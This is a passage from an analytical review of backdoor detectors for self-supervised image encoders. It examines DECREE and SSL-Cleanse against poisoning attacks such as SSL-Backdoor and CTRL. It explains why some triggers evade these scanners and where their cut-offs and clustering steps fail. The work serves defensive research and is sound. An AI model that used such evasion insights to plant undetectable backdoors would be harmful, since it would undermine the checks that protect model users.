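With an image target, the attacker pulls every triggered image towards one embedding. A text target is a set of captions, which Feng and colleagues made by inserting the target word into 18 templates, such as "a blurry photo of a {}" and "a good photo of the {}". Each caption has its own embedding, and the attack pulls triggered images towards all of them, so the embeddings of triggered images end up less concentrated than with an image target.

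A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each triggered image lands exactly on one of $K$ captions, in equal shares, and that two different captions have an average similarity of $s$. The average similarity among triggered images is then

$$\frac{1}{K} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)s.$$

With 18 captions, this exceeds 0.99 only if $s$ is above about 0.989, so the text encoder would have to give the captions almost identical embeddings. Real triggered images probably don't divide up so neatly, and the image encoder may map them to a compromise between the captions. But DECREE's constraint leaves a margin of only 0.01, so even a modest spread could make the planted trigger fail to meet it. The search then has to change more of the image than the trigger does, and the reading rises.

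This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The captions for "priority" and "truck" use the same 18 templates, and DECREE caught all 24 of those encoders. "One" may be a harder target because the word is ambiguous. "A photo of the one" needn't refer to a digit, and the text encoder might give such captions more varied embeddings. The three misses may also have been the weakest backdoors in the group. The paper doesn't list individual z-scores, which would help settle this.

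### Changing the trigger and the images

Feng and colleagues then varied the trigger, using CIFAR-10 encoders with the digit one as the target. For each version of the trigger, they averaged the readings of five trojaned encoders. The second column of the table gives the PL1-norm of the planted trigger, for comparison with what the search found.

| Planted trigger | Its own PL1-norm | PL1-norm of the inverted trigger |
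|---|---|---|
| White, 5 × 5 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| White, 7 × 7 | 0.048 | 0.014 |
| White, 10 × 10 | 0.098 | 0.037 |
| White, 12 × 12 | 0.141 | 0.044 |
| White, 14 × 14 | 0.191 | 0.049 |
| White, 10 × 10, centre | 0.098 | 0.044 |
| White, 10 × 10, upper left | 0.098 | 0.040 |
| Purple, 10 × 10 | 0.098 | 0.081 |
| Green, 10 × 10 | 0.098 | 0.082 |
| Random texture, 10 × 10 | 0.098 | 0.016 |

The reading rises more slowly than the area of the trigger. A 14 by 14 square covers almost a fifth of the image and is nearly eight times as large as a 5 by 5 one, but its reading is only about four times as high and still half the cut-off. The position of the square makes little difference. Textured triggers are the easiest to detect, with readings below 0.02.

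Colour matters much more. With a green square the average reading was 0.082, more than twice that for a white square and close to the cut-off of 0.1. The paper gives no spread for the five encoders in this average, so one or two could have been above the cut-off. The main study used only white squares, so the 330 trojaned encoders detected out of 333 all had a trigger colour that DECREE detects fairly easily. Feng and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that self-supervised training distorts the colours of images, which makes encoders less sensitive to hue, so the search might need more pixels to reproduce the effect of a coloured square.

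The number of images available to the defender made almost no difference. The average reading was 0.037 with 1,000 images, 0.035 with 100 and 0.034 with 50, so a defender could evidently collect enough by hand. However, these readings all come from trojaned encoders, and clean encoders are the harder test. It is easier to make 50 images look alike than 1,000, so a smaller set could also lower the reading of a clean encoder. Clean readings have less room to fall, and the ImageNet example at 0.111 would cause a false alarm if it dropped by only a tenth. The tests of trigger size, colour and position have the same limitation, but it matters less there because a clean encoder has no planted trigger to vary.

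Feng and colleagues searched both clean and trojaned CIFAR-10 encoders for triggers using STL-10 photographs, and the readings for the two groups remained clearly separate. This supports their argument that the defender doesn't need the original training data, although STL-10 is a fairly mild test because, like CIFAR-10, it has ten classes of animals and vehicles. They count the CLIP encoders as a second example, since CLIP's training data isn't public. But they had trained those encoders further on ImageNet, and the data folder in their code repository contains only CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The CLIP searches may therefore have used the same kind of images that the encoders had just been trained on.

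### Running time

DECREE takes about 16 seconds on a ResNet-18 encoder and 20 seconds on a ResNet-34. Feng and colleagues compared it with Neural Cleanse and ABS on trojaned CIFAR-10 encoders whose target was the digit one. They gave the two older scanners full access to SVHN, the labelled dataset that contains the target. The table shows average times in minutes.

| Step | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
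|---|---|---|
| DECREE | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Neural Cleanse | 4.75 | 9.71 |
| ABS | 2.80 | 5.52 |
| Training the classifier that Neural Cleanse and ABS scan | 64.66 | 63.99 |

DECREE was 11 to 29 times faster excluding the training, and more than 200 times faster including it. But the training time varies widely with the downstream task. In the earlier experiment with three classifiers, training the STL-10 classifier took only 15 minutes.

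DECREE is faster than Neural Cleanse mostly because it runs one search instead of one per label. Neural Cleanse took 4.75 minutes on SVHN, which has ten classes. That is about 28 seconds per class, and a single DECREE search isn't dramatically shorter. The time saved grows with the number of labels. In Feng and colleagues' experiment with three classifiers, Neural Cleanse took 16 minutes on GTSRB, which has 43 classes.

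ABS is slower for a different reason. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) scans a classifier by changing the activity of individual neurons and measuring the effect on each output label. It treats a neuron as suspicious if raising its activity strongly favours one label whatever the input. ABS then tries to reconstruct triggers only for the suspicious neurons instead of running a full search for every label, so its time barely changed between SVHN and GTSRB (2.96 and 3.13 minutes). It can also work with a single image per label, but it still needs output labels to observe.

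All of these times are for small encoders and images of 32 by 32 pixels. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many pixels, and Feng and colleagues give no times for their ImageNet or CLIP encoders. On a large encoder, one search will still take less time than many, but it will probably take more than 20 seconds. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* does describe DECREE as computationally light on CLIP.

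### What the strong attacks can show

Leaving out weak attacks is reasonable because a backdoor that rarely works poses little threat, so missing it does little harm. Without a minimum success rate, the study would also have counted failed attempts to plant a backdoor as trojaned encoders, which would have made DECREE's misses hard to interpret.

A minimum attack success rate of 99% is very high, though. An encoder would be unsafe if its trigger made a traffic-sign classifier misread half of the signs it appeared on, but the study would have excluded that encoder if the attack had an image target. The high minimum probably favours DECREE, because an attack that almost never fails has likely pulled its triggered images close together, and DECREE's search relies on that closeness. In Feng and colleagues' stress test, encoders made to evade DECREE reached an average reading of 0.14, but their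 attack success rate fell to about 70%.

The 99% test for attack success can also exclude encoders that DECREE would probably detect, so the selection doesn't entirely favour DECREE. Attack success depends on the downstream classifier as well as the encoder, and Jia and colleagues' experiment with different truck photographs showed that a classifier can misclassify the target picture itself. In that case, an encoder would fail the test even if it mapped every triggered image to that picture's embedding.

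The 333 trojaned encoders are also less varied than their number suggests. They come from 18 combinations of training data, architecture and target, with up to 30 encoders in each, and the trigger is always a white square in the same corner. This repetition helps check whether a search with a random starting point works reliably, and on strong backdoors of this kind it clearly does. The results can't be used to estimate how many of the trojaned encoders in circulation DECREE would catch, since attackers may use other triggers and methods. Feng and colleagues tried three further attacks outside the main study, all of which poison training images, and DECREE missed two of them.

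## Encoders poisoned through their training images, which DECREE misses

DECREE missed two poisoning attacks, SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, and caught a third, CorruptEncoder. The attackers don't control the training, so they have to rely on ordinary self-supervised learning to link the trigger to a class.

### A patch on the images of one category

Saha and colleagues described the SSL-Backdoor attack in 2021. They pasted a small coloured patch on half the images in one target category of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. These were about 650 images, or 0.5% of the training set. They trained encoders on the poisoned set, then trained a classifier on each encoder with clean labelled images. To test the attack, they pasted the patch on every test image and counted how many the classifier wrongly assigned to the target category.

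With classifiers trained on 1% of the labels, the poisoned encoders led to an average of 461 patched images being misclassified as the target for MoCo v2 and 1,442 for BYOL, across ten combinations of target and patch. For encoders trained on clean data, the averages were about 23 and 15. The test set has 5,000 images, 50 of them from the target category, so the attack success rates for the poisoned encoders were about 9% and 29%. These rates varied a lot between targets. For BYOL, the rate was about 6% when the target was a vacuum cleaner and 74% when it was a gas mask.

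Saha and colleagues also tried two older algorithms, Jigsaw, which trains an encoder to put shuffled pieces of an image back in order, and RotNet, which trains it to tell how far an image has been rotated. The patch had little effect on either, raising the average count from 47 to 58 for Jigsaw and from 49 to 63 for RotNet. Saha and colleagues think the two algorithms resist the attack because neither trains the encoder to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of an image. But they are not attractive replacements, because their classifiers were only about 20% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 50% for MoCo v2 and 62% for BYOL.

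### A faint change spread over the whole image

Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, blamed SSL-Backdoor's modest success on its patch, which random cropping easily cuts off or distorts during training. Their attack, CTRL, makes a faint change in the image's frequency domain, which produces a fine repeating pattern over the whole picture. The pattern survives cropping and is very hard to see. As in SSL-Backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger only to images of the target class, poisoning at most 1% of the training data.

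Several groups have since measured both attacks. Much of the same team compared them again in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023). Zhang, Liu and colleagues used them as baselines for CorruptEncoder in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (2022), and Zheng and colleagues used them to test SSL-Cleanse. The table shows the attack success rates in per cent. The MoCo column combines results for MoCo and MoCo v2, and the figures for Saha and colleagues are the converted ones from above.

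| Attack and training data | Measured by | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues (2022) | 33.2 | – | 46.2 |
| | Li and colleagues (2023) | 33.2 | 53.1 | 49.2 |
| | Zheng and colleagues | 42.2 | 38.0 | 48.3 |
| SSL-Backdoor, ImageNet-100 | Saha and colleagues | – | 9 | 29 |
| | Li and colleagues (2022) | 10.2 | – | 7.6 |
| | Zhang and colleagues | – | 5.5 | – |
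| | Zheng and colleagues | 31.9 | 35.1 | 33.2 |
| CTRL, CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues (2022) | 85.3 | – | 61.9 |
| | Li and colleagues (2023) | 98.3 | 89.1 | 61.5 |
| | Zheng and colleagues | 81.8 | 77.5 | 60.5 |
| CTRL, ImageNet-100 | Li and colleagues (2022) | 20.4 | – | 37.9 |
| | Li and colleagues (2023) | 42.4 | 48.1 | 45.1 |
| | Zhang and colleagues | – | 28.8 | – |
| | Zheng and colleagues | 45.0 | 35.7 | 45.1 |

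(The 53.1% for MoCo may be a labelling slip. The 2022 paper gives exactly the same success rate and accuracy for another algorithm, SimSiam, and a second experiment in the 2023 paper gives 45.6% for MoCo.)

CTRL did better than SSL-Backdoor wherever one group tested both on the same encoder type and data. The figures for SSL-Backdoor on ImageNet-100 run from 5.5% to 35.1% and are harder to reconcile, since the groups used different image sizes, shares of poisoned images and downstream classifiers. An "SSL-Backdoor encoder" can therefore be anything from barely trojaned to fairly dangerous.

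CorruptEncoder also uses a patch but ties it to a few particular objects from the target class, whereas SSL-Backdoor uses hundreds of different images. Zhang and colleagues reached a 96.2% success rate on ImageNet-100 with MoCo v2, using three such objects and poisoning 0.5% of the training data.

### DECREE's readings

Feng and colleagues report a PL1-norm of about 0.08 for CorruptEncoder and about 0.23 for both SSL-Backdoor and CTRL. DECREE flags encoders below 0.1, so it detected CorruptEncoder but missed the other two attacks. These results come from a short appendix that doesn't state the number of encoders or the training algorithm and includes no clean encoders for comparison, so they are much weaker evidence than the main study.

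An encoder with a reading of 0.23 looks cleaner than any of the five clean examples from Feng and colleagues, which had readings between 0.111 and 0.191. A cut-off high enough to catch SSL-Backdoor and CTRL would therefore have flagged all five clean encoders too.

The trigger DECREE reconstructed for SSL-Backdoor is also much larger than the planted one. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, the patch was 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of a 224 by 224 image. If that patch brought the average similarity above 0.99, a perfect search would have returned a PL1-norm of 0.05 or less. So either the search failed badly or the patch doesn't make the embeddings that similar.

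Two later papers repeat the result without adding to it. *GhostEncoder* (2023) cites the 0.23 readings and Feng and colleagues' explanation of them. Zheng and colleagues write that DECREE detects attacks of this kind with about 50% accuracy, but they describe no experiment of their own to support it and cite only the DECREE paper, which doesn't contain that figure. They may have inferred it from the makeup of their own test set, which had equal numbers of clean and trojaned encoders. A detector that calls every encoder clean would be right half the time on such a set. This would fit the 0.23 readings, but it assumes that DECREE misses every poisoned encoder and never flags a clean one, which nobody had shown.

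### Why the embeddings need not collapse

Unlike BadEncoder, SSL-Backdoor and CTRL add the trigger only to training images of the target category. If that category is "tabby cat", the training data contains no dogs or trucks with the trigger, and nothing in the training forces a dog and a truck that both carry the trigger to have the same embedding.

Saha and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns the patch as one more feature of the target category, like whiskers on a cat. The patch is easy to learn because it always looks the same. They also tested another explanation, that the attack works because one altered copy of an image contains the patch and the other doesn't, which would teach the encoder to treat the patch and the cat as equivalent. When only one copy had the patch during training, the average count for MoCo v2 dropped from 461 to 52, so this is probably not the main mechanism.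 In their plot of a poisoned encoder's embedding space, patched images lie close to the target category, which is enough for a classifier to mislabel them whether or not they lie close to one another.

A simple model from Li and colleagues' 2022 paper helps to show how large the gap between these two conditions can be. They treat the embedding of a triggered image as a mixture of the embedding of the image, $f(x)$, and that of the trigger, $f(r)$:

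$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r),$$

where $\alpha$ is the trigger's share. Suppose that the embeddings of two different images and of the trigger all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity between the two triggered images is then

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}.$$

This is 0.5 when the trigger's share is one half and 0.94 when it is 0.8. DECREE's search requires a value above 0.99, which takes a share above about 0.91, or ten times that of the rest of the picture. Fooling a classifier takes much less. If training has placed the trigger's embedding in the target class, a triggered image is closer to that class than to its own once the share passes roughly one half. For shares between about 0.5 and 0.91, the backdoor therefore works but the planted trigger falls short of DECREE's threshold.

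Attackers who can only poison images have a reason to stay in that range, because the poisoned images must still resemble the target class or training will not link the trigger to it. Li and colleagues checked this by finding the 100 nearest neighbours of each triggered image in the embedding space and counting how many belonged to the target class. As they strengthened CTRL's trigger, the share rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0, and attack success rose and fell slightly later. The 2023 paper found a similar rise and fall as patches got larger. With labelled training, the attack kept working as the trigger got stronger.

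Some evidence, however, suggests that these encoders do have something like DECREE's dense area. On a SimCLR encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, Li and colleagues found in 2023 that triggered images formed a tighter cluster than any of the ten ordinary classes. They also found that when the downstream task had different classes from the training data, most triggered images ended up in a single wrong class. But the paper rescales the distances so that the tightest cluster gets a value of zero, so its average similarity could be 0.99 or 0.8. It is also unclear whether the triggered images came from all classes or only from the target class, where they would be fairly similar anyway. The embeddings of triggered images probably do gather in these encoders, but perhaps not tightly enough for DECREE to detect.

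### Why a mask suits CTRL badly

CTRL presents a second difficulty. DECREE penalizes trigger size, which suits patches, but CTRL changes the whole image slightly. Zheng and colleagues argue that trigger size therefore can't reveal such an attack, so for CTRL their detector measures the strength of the inverted pattern instead.

This is broadly right, although a faint enough blend could still fall below DECREE's cut-off. To shift every pixel of a mid-grey image by 5% of the colour range, the search can blend in 10% pure black or white, which gives a PL1-norm of exactly 0.1. The larger problem may be that blending is the wrong operation. It moves every pixel towards a fixed colour, so dark and light pixels change by different amounts, while CTRL makes nearly the same change to each image whatever its colours. Blending can only approximate this, and gradient descent may not find a fine repeating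 pattern from a random start.

### A weak attack or the wrong statistic

Feng and colleagues explain the two misses differently. They put CTRL outside their threat model because its trigger is not a patch. They attribute the SSL-Backdoor miss to the attack itself, which succeeded less than 10% of the time, whereas they designed DECREE for attacks that succeed more than 99% of the time. On this view, the SSL-Backdoor encoder was barely trojaned, which left DECREE little to detect.

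How weak that is depends on the downstream task, which they don't name. Guessing would give 10% with ten classes but only 1% with 100, in which case a rate of 9% would be a real but unreliable backdoor. The figure matches a remark by Zhang and colleagues that Saha and colleagues' counts convert to success rates below 10%. That is true of the MoCo v2 average but not of the BYOL average, which is about 29%.

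Two of Feng and colleagues' other results support their explanation. CorruptEncoder also poisons training images, yet DECREE caught it, so a strong poisoning attack with a patch can be detectable. (It is also the attack most likely to concentrate its triggered images, because it ties the patch to so few objects.) And in their stress test of encoders built to evade DECREE, the average reading rose as attack success fell:

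| Attack success | Average PL1-norm |
|---|---|
| 99.7% | 0.056 |
| 93.6% | 0.084 |
| 69.9% | 0.140 |
| 31.0% | 0.276 |

Those encoders differ from SSL-Backdoor's in more than their success rate, so the trend may not apply to SSL-Backdoor. If it does, Zheng and colleagues' SSL-Backdoor encoders, which had success rates of 32% to 48%, would give readings above 0.2, and DECREE would pass them as clean. That would be a serious miss, because even a trigger that works on a third of images is a serious flaw. However, Zheng and colleagues did not run DECREE on these encoders, so their success rates show only that SSL-Backdoor can be much stronger than the version Feng and colleagues tested.

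The best evidence that weakness does not fully explain the misses comes from Neural Cleanse, a different scanner. In 2023, Li and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 models with both kinds of trigger. For each trigger, they scanned one model trained with labels and one classifier built on a SimCLR encoder.

| Trigger | Training | Attack success | Neural Cleanse index (alarm above 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
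| Patch | with labels | 31.5% | 4.57 |
| Patch | SimCLR | 33.2% | 1.09 |
| Frequency change | with labels | 66.7% | 1.47 |
| Frequency change | SimCLR | 98.3% | 0.72 |

The two patch models come from the same poisoned images and have almost the same success rate, but Neural Cleanse found the backdoor only in the model trained with labels. A scanner for small triggers can therefore detect a patch with a success rate of about 30%, but something about self-supervised training apparently prevents detection. With the frequency trigger, the index stayed below 2 even for the model trained with labels, which suggests that the trigger's shape also makes detection harder. Neural Cleanse looks for triggers that push images into a class, while DECREE looks for triggers that make their embeddings alike, so these results can't establish whether the same explanations apply to DECREE.

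A direct test, which needs no search, would stamp the real trigger on images of all classes and measure their average similarity, as Feng and colleagues did for BadEncoder. If the similarity is above 0.99 and DECREE still returns 0.23, the search or the mask is at fault. If it is well below 0.99, the real trigger doesn't produce the collapse that DECREE looks for.

One could test whether a stronger attack would change that by repeating the measurement on SSL-Backdoor encoders with a range of success rates, and comparing them with clean encoders trained in the same way and BadEncoder encoders with matching success rates. Such a range is feasible, since Saha and colleagues raised the average count for MoCo v2 from 461 to 1,683, a success rate of about 34%, by doubling the share of poisoned images. If DECREE misses SSL-Backdoor because the attack is weak, its readings should fall as the success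 rate rises, and the two attacks should give similar readings at the same success rate. If the statistic is wrong for this kind of attack, the readings for SSL-Backdoor should stay close to those for clean encoders even when the backdoor works well.

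## SSL-Cleanse: grouping images into clusters that stand in for labels

Zheng and colleagues designed SSL-Cleanse to detect SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, the two attacks that DECREE misses. It adapts Neural Cleanse's class-by-class search to encoders by grouping the defender's unlabelled images into clusters with similar embeddings and using the clusters in place of classes. The search targets each cluster in turn and uses the others for comparison. In slides for the 2024 conference version, Zheng and colleagues call the clusters "pseudo labels".

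### Estimating the number of clusters

SSL-Cleanse forms the clusters with K-means, which requires the number of clusters, $K$, to be set in advance. K-means places $K$ centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It always returns $K$ clusters, even if the data has no clusters. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, warns that this can give a false impression of success.

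To choose $K$, SSL-Cleanse tries each value in a preset list and calculates a silhouette score for the result. For an image $i$, let $a(i)$ be the average distance from its embedding to the others in its own cluster. Let $b(i)$ be the average distance to the embeddings in another cluster, using whichever cluster makes this smallest. The silhouette of the image is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}.$$

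An image with $a = 0.4$ and $b = 1.0$ scores 0.6. A score near 1 means the image is well inside its cluster, a score near 0 means it is between two clusters, and a negative score means it is closer to a different cluster. Averaging the scores over all images gives one score for each $K$.

The simplest rule would be to take the $K$ with the highest score. SSL-Cleanse instead uses Kneedle, an algorithm that looks for a bend in a curve, here the point after which adding clusters stops improving the score much. Kneedle smooths the curve, rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1 and measures how far the curve rises above the diagonal:

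$$D(K) = \frac{s(K)-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}} - \frac{K-K_{\min}}{K_{\max}-K_{\min}}.$$

A peak in $D$ is a candidate for the bend. A bumpy curve can have several peaks, and a sensitivity setting determines how far $D$ has to fall after a peak before Kneedle accepts that peak.

On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, plain Kneedle put the bend at 20. It probably stopped at a chance bump, since K-means starts from random centres and its results vary somewhat from one value of $K$ to the next. Zheng and colleagues therefore average each score with those for neighbouring values of $K$ before looking for the bend. Suppose the scores for five successive values are 0.10, 0.30, 0.24, 0.33 and 0.36. The second looks like a peak, but averaging each of the middle three with its two neighbours gives 0.21, 0.29 and 0.31, and the peak disappears. With this sliding-window average, Kneedle put the bend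 at 100, and detection was more accurate than with the plain estimate.

That improvement makes sense, because 20 clusters would hold five classes each on average. Suppose that images of the same class have identical embeddings and the embeddings of different classes are at right angles. If a cluster contains $m$ classes in equal shares, the average cosine similarity between any single embedding and the images in that cluster is at most $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is about 0.45 for five classes. Even a perfect trigger for one of those classes would then look like a poor trigger for the cluster.

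Using too many clusters is probably safer than using too few. If K-means splits the attacker's target class into three clusters, all three should have small triggers, and they will still stand out if most other clusters have larger ones. The main drawback is the extra computing time.

### How far the estimate depends on the list

Getting exactly 100 clusters on a dataset with 100 classes is encouraging, but a defender has to write the list of candidate values without knowing the number of classes. In the slides by Zheng and colleagues, the plot for ImageNet-100 runs from about 10 to 150, so 100 is well inside the range. A defender using the same list could not get 1,000, the number of classes in the full ImageNet.

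Even when the list contains the right value, its range affects the answer, because Kneedle rescales the curve to that range. For a smooth curve that rises steeply and then levels off, $D$ peaks where the slope equals the average slope over the list. Adding larger values of $K$, where the curve is nearly flat, lowers the average slope and moves the detected bend to a larger $K$. If the score rose like $1-e^{-K/20}$, the bend would be at about 49 for a list from 10 to 150 and at about 63 for a list from 10 to 300.

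Schubert showed this sensitivity on artificial data. The table compares the number of clusters Kneedle chooses with the number that has the highest silhouette score.

| Artificial data | True clusters | Largest K tried | Kneedle | Highest silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three overlapping groups | 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| | | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Many groups | 25 | 50 | 8 | 21 |
| | | 100 | 10 | 21 |
| Points scattered evenly | none | 10 | 4 | 4 |
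| | | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| One bell-shaped cloud | 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| | | 25 | 6 | 3 |

These numbers don't transfer directly to SSL-Cleanse, because Schubert applied Kneedle to a different curve, the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. That sum keeps falling as $K$ grows, while a silhouette curve can rise and fall. But the rescaling is the same, so the list of $K$ values should matter for SSL-Cleanse too. The sliding window doesn't remove the problem and may add to it, since a window of three neighbouring entries covers a much wider span of $K$ when the list goes up in tens than in twos.

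SSL-Cleanse already computes the silhouette scores, so choosing the number of clusters with the highest score would take no extra computation. Adding lower-scoring values to the list can't change that choice, but it can still be wrong. This method gave 21 clusters for the data with 25 groups, because it joined groups that touched, and it found clusters in data that had none.

### Images without tidy classes

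The number of clusters, $K$, is also unusually easy to estimate for ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10, because each dataset has a fixed set of categories with roughly equal numbers of images. A defender's own collection may contain a thousand street scenes, a few hundred pets and some screenshots, and there may be no correct $K$ for it.

In the largest relevant test, *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) used encoders trained on ImageNet to embed 26 datasets, clustered the embeddings and compared the clusters with human labels. Datasets and encoders with higher silhouette scores tended to have clusters that matched the labels better, which supports using the score when there are no labels. The relationship was stronger when they compressed the embeddings to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring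 points together, before clustering quality was scored. When the number of clusters is unknown, they recommend the clustering with the highest silhouette score in that compressed space, rather than the one at a bend in the curve.

The clusters matched broad categories much better than narrow ones. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 10,000 plant and animal species, they agreed well with labels such as "kingdom" and "class" but captured at most 10% of the information in the species labels. On house numbers from SVHN, the clusters matched the digits' colour and font more closely than their values. For three self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders, agreement between clusters and object classes fell from about 59% to between 40% and 48% when the backgrounds in the test images came from randomly chosen images instead of images of the same class.

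SSL-Cleanse may still work when its clusters don't match the classes, because it never uses class names. It needs a cluster near where the trigger sends images in the embedding space. If the attacker's target is Rottweilers and K-means groups all dogs together, images with the trigger should still move towards the dog cluster. The other dogs would shift the cluster's average away from the Rottweilers and weaken the signal, but it might still be strong enough to detect the trojan.

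A missing cluster is more serious because SSL-Cleanse, unlike DECREE, searches only toward clusters that the defender's images form. If the target is the digit one and the defender has only photographs of animals and vehicles, there is no cluster of digits, and the search may miss the backdoor's shortcut. This matters less for SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, whose target is a category in the training data. A defender with a sample of that data will usually have some images of the target, although a rare category might not get its own cluster.

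### Two searches for each cluster

After K-means has grouped the images into clusters, SSL-Cleanse treats each cluster in turn as the possible target. It stamps a trigger on images from the other clusters and adjusts the trigger's mask $m$ and pattern $\Delta$ to move the embeddings of the stamped images towards those of images in the target cluster. It does this twice, with a different size penalty each time, because the defender doesn't know whether the trigger is a patch or a faint change to the whole image.

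Let $x'$ be a stamped image from another cluster, $x_i$ an ordinary image from target cluster $i$, and $f$ the encoder. The loss for patches is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} = -\cos\big(f(x'),\,f(x_i)\big) + \lambda\,|m|,$$

where $|m|$ is the size of the mask and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. For whole-image triggers it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} = -\cos\big(f(x'),\,f(x_i)\big) + \lambda\,\|m\cdot\Delta\|,$$

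where $\|\cdot\|$ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares.

Zheng and colleagues label both losses "MSE", for mean squared error, although the formulas use cosine similarity. The slip is mostly harmless. If $u$ and $v$ are embeddings scaled to length 1, then

$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v),$$

so reducing the squared distance between them is the same as raising their cosine similarity. Someone who implemented the label literally, with unscaled embeddings, would get a different detector, because the lengths of the embeddings would then matter too.

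The two penalties rank triggers differently. On a CIFAR-10 image, a solid white patch of 10 by 10 pixels has a mask size of 100, counting one mask value per pixel. Blending a uniform grey into the whole image at 20% strength gives a mask size of about 205, so the blend is twice as large as the patch under the first penalty. Under the second penalty, the patch scores about 17.3 and the blend 5.5, less than a third as much. Squaring makes small values much smaller, so the L2 norm favours a faint change across the whole image over a strong change in a few places. A search with the second penalty therefore has a better chance of finding a trigger like CTRL's.

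The second penalty has a weakness if SSL-Cleanse stamps images with Neural Cleanse's equation. When the pattern is black, all the values in $\Delta$ are 0, so $\|m\cdot\Delta\|$ is 0 even if the mask replaces the entire picture. (If the encoder's preprocessing shifts the colour values, some other colour takes the place of black.) A mask that large turns every image into the same blank picture. This lowers the loss only for a cluster close to the blank picture's embedding, but such a cluster could appear to have a tiny trigger even in a clean encoder. Stamping changes an image by $m\cdot(\Delta-x)$, and penalising that instead would fix the problem.

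### Why aiming at a cluster can help

Searching for a cluster may suit poisoned encoders better than searching for embedding collapse. In the mixture model from Li and colleagues, let $\alpha$ again be the trigger's share of the embedding, with the embeddings of the images and the trigger at right angles. If the trigger's embedding points towards the target cluster, the cosine similarity between a triggered image and the target is

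$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}},$$

which is the square root of the similarity between two different triggered images. With a share of one half, triggered images have a similarity of 0.71 to the target but only 0.5 to one another. With a share of 0.8, the figures are 0.97 and 0.94.

Triggered images thus get close to the target before they get equally close to one another. The SSL-Cleanse loss also has no strict threshold like DECREE's, and it decreases with any movement towards the cluster. A reconstructed trigger can therefore be small even if it moves images only most of the way there.

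Without a threshold, however, trigger sizes are harder to compare. The search balances similarity against trigger size, and the result depends on $\lambda$. In a loose cluster, the images have quite different embeddings, so no trigger can bring an image close to all of them. Enlarging the trigger may then add so little similarity that the search settles on a small one, which looks suspicious although it barely works. Neural Cleanse avoids this with its 99% requirement. A defender who keeps $\lambda$ fixed should at least check that each trigger moves images into its cluster before comparing sizes.

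### Finding the abnormally small trigger

The searches return two triggers per cluster, or 200 in total for ImageNet-100. Mask sizes and L2 norms are on different scales, so each trigger has to be compared with others of the same kind. SSL-Cleanse then applies Neural Cleanse's outlier test, flagging the encoder if any trigger is smaller than the median and has an anomaly index above 2.

Suppose there are ten clusters and the trigger sizes are

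$$40,\ 90,\ 95,\ 97,\ 98,\ 100,\ 100,\ 102,\ 105,\ 110.$$

The median is 99, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. The distances from it are 59, 9, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 3, 6 and 11, and their median is 3.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives a scaled deviation of 5.19. The trigger of size 40 has an index of 59 / 5.19 = 11.4, so SSL-Cleanse flags the encoder. The trigger of size 110 has an index of 2.1, also above the cut-off, but SSL-Cleanse ignores it because it is larger than the median, and an unusually large trigger only means that a cluster is hard to reach.

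SSL-Cleanse also uses the triggers it flags to repair the encoder, retraining it to give an image the same embedding with the trigger as without it.

Most of the sizes in this example are very close together, which makes the test strict. Any trigger smaller than 88.6 would count as abnormal, including one of size 88, which is only 11% below the median. The sizes vary more in the traffic-sign classifier that Wang and colleagues use to illustrate their code, where a trigger has to be about 41% below the median before the index reaches 2. The same cut-off can therefore flag a much smaller difference in one model than in another.

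The number of clusters matters too, because a single small trigger is enough to flag the encoder. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the middle. If the trigger sizes of a clean encoder followed that distribution and were independent, the chance of at least one false flag among $K$ clusters would be roughly

$$1-0.977^K,$$

which is 21% for 10 clusters and 90% for 100. Running a second search for every cluster adds further chances.

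Real trigger sizes may not behave like this. For the 2019 face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the calculation predicts about 29 false flags, but Neural Cleanse produced no false flags on the clean version and 23 on the infected one. So a cut-off of 2 is probably too low for an encoder with many clusters, unless the defender has tested that cut-off on clean encoders or examines each flagged trigger more closely.

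### Relative and fixed cut-offs

DECREE uses one fixed cut-off for all encoders, even though their normal readings differ. SSL-Cleanse compares an encoder's triggers only with one another. If every size in the example above were three times as large, the index of the smallest would still be 11.4. A defender can therefore scan an unfamiliar architecture without first collecting clean encoders of the same kind to learn the normal trigger size.

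The drawback is that the test doesn't account for the triggers' absolute size. If the sizes in the example were percentages of the image, SSL-Cleanse would flag an encoder whose smallest trigger covers 40% of the picture. DECREE's cut-off would rule out a trigger that large.

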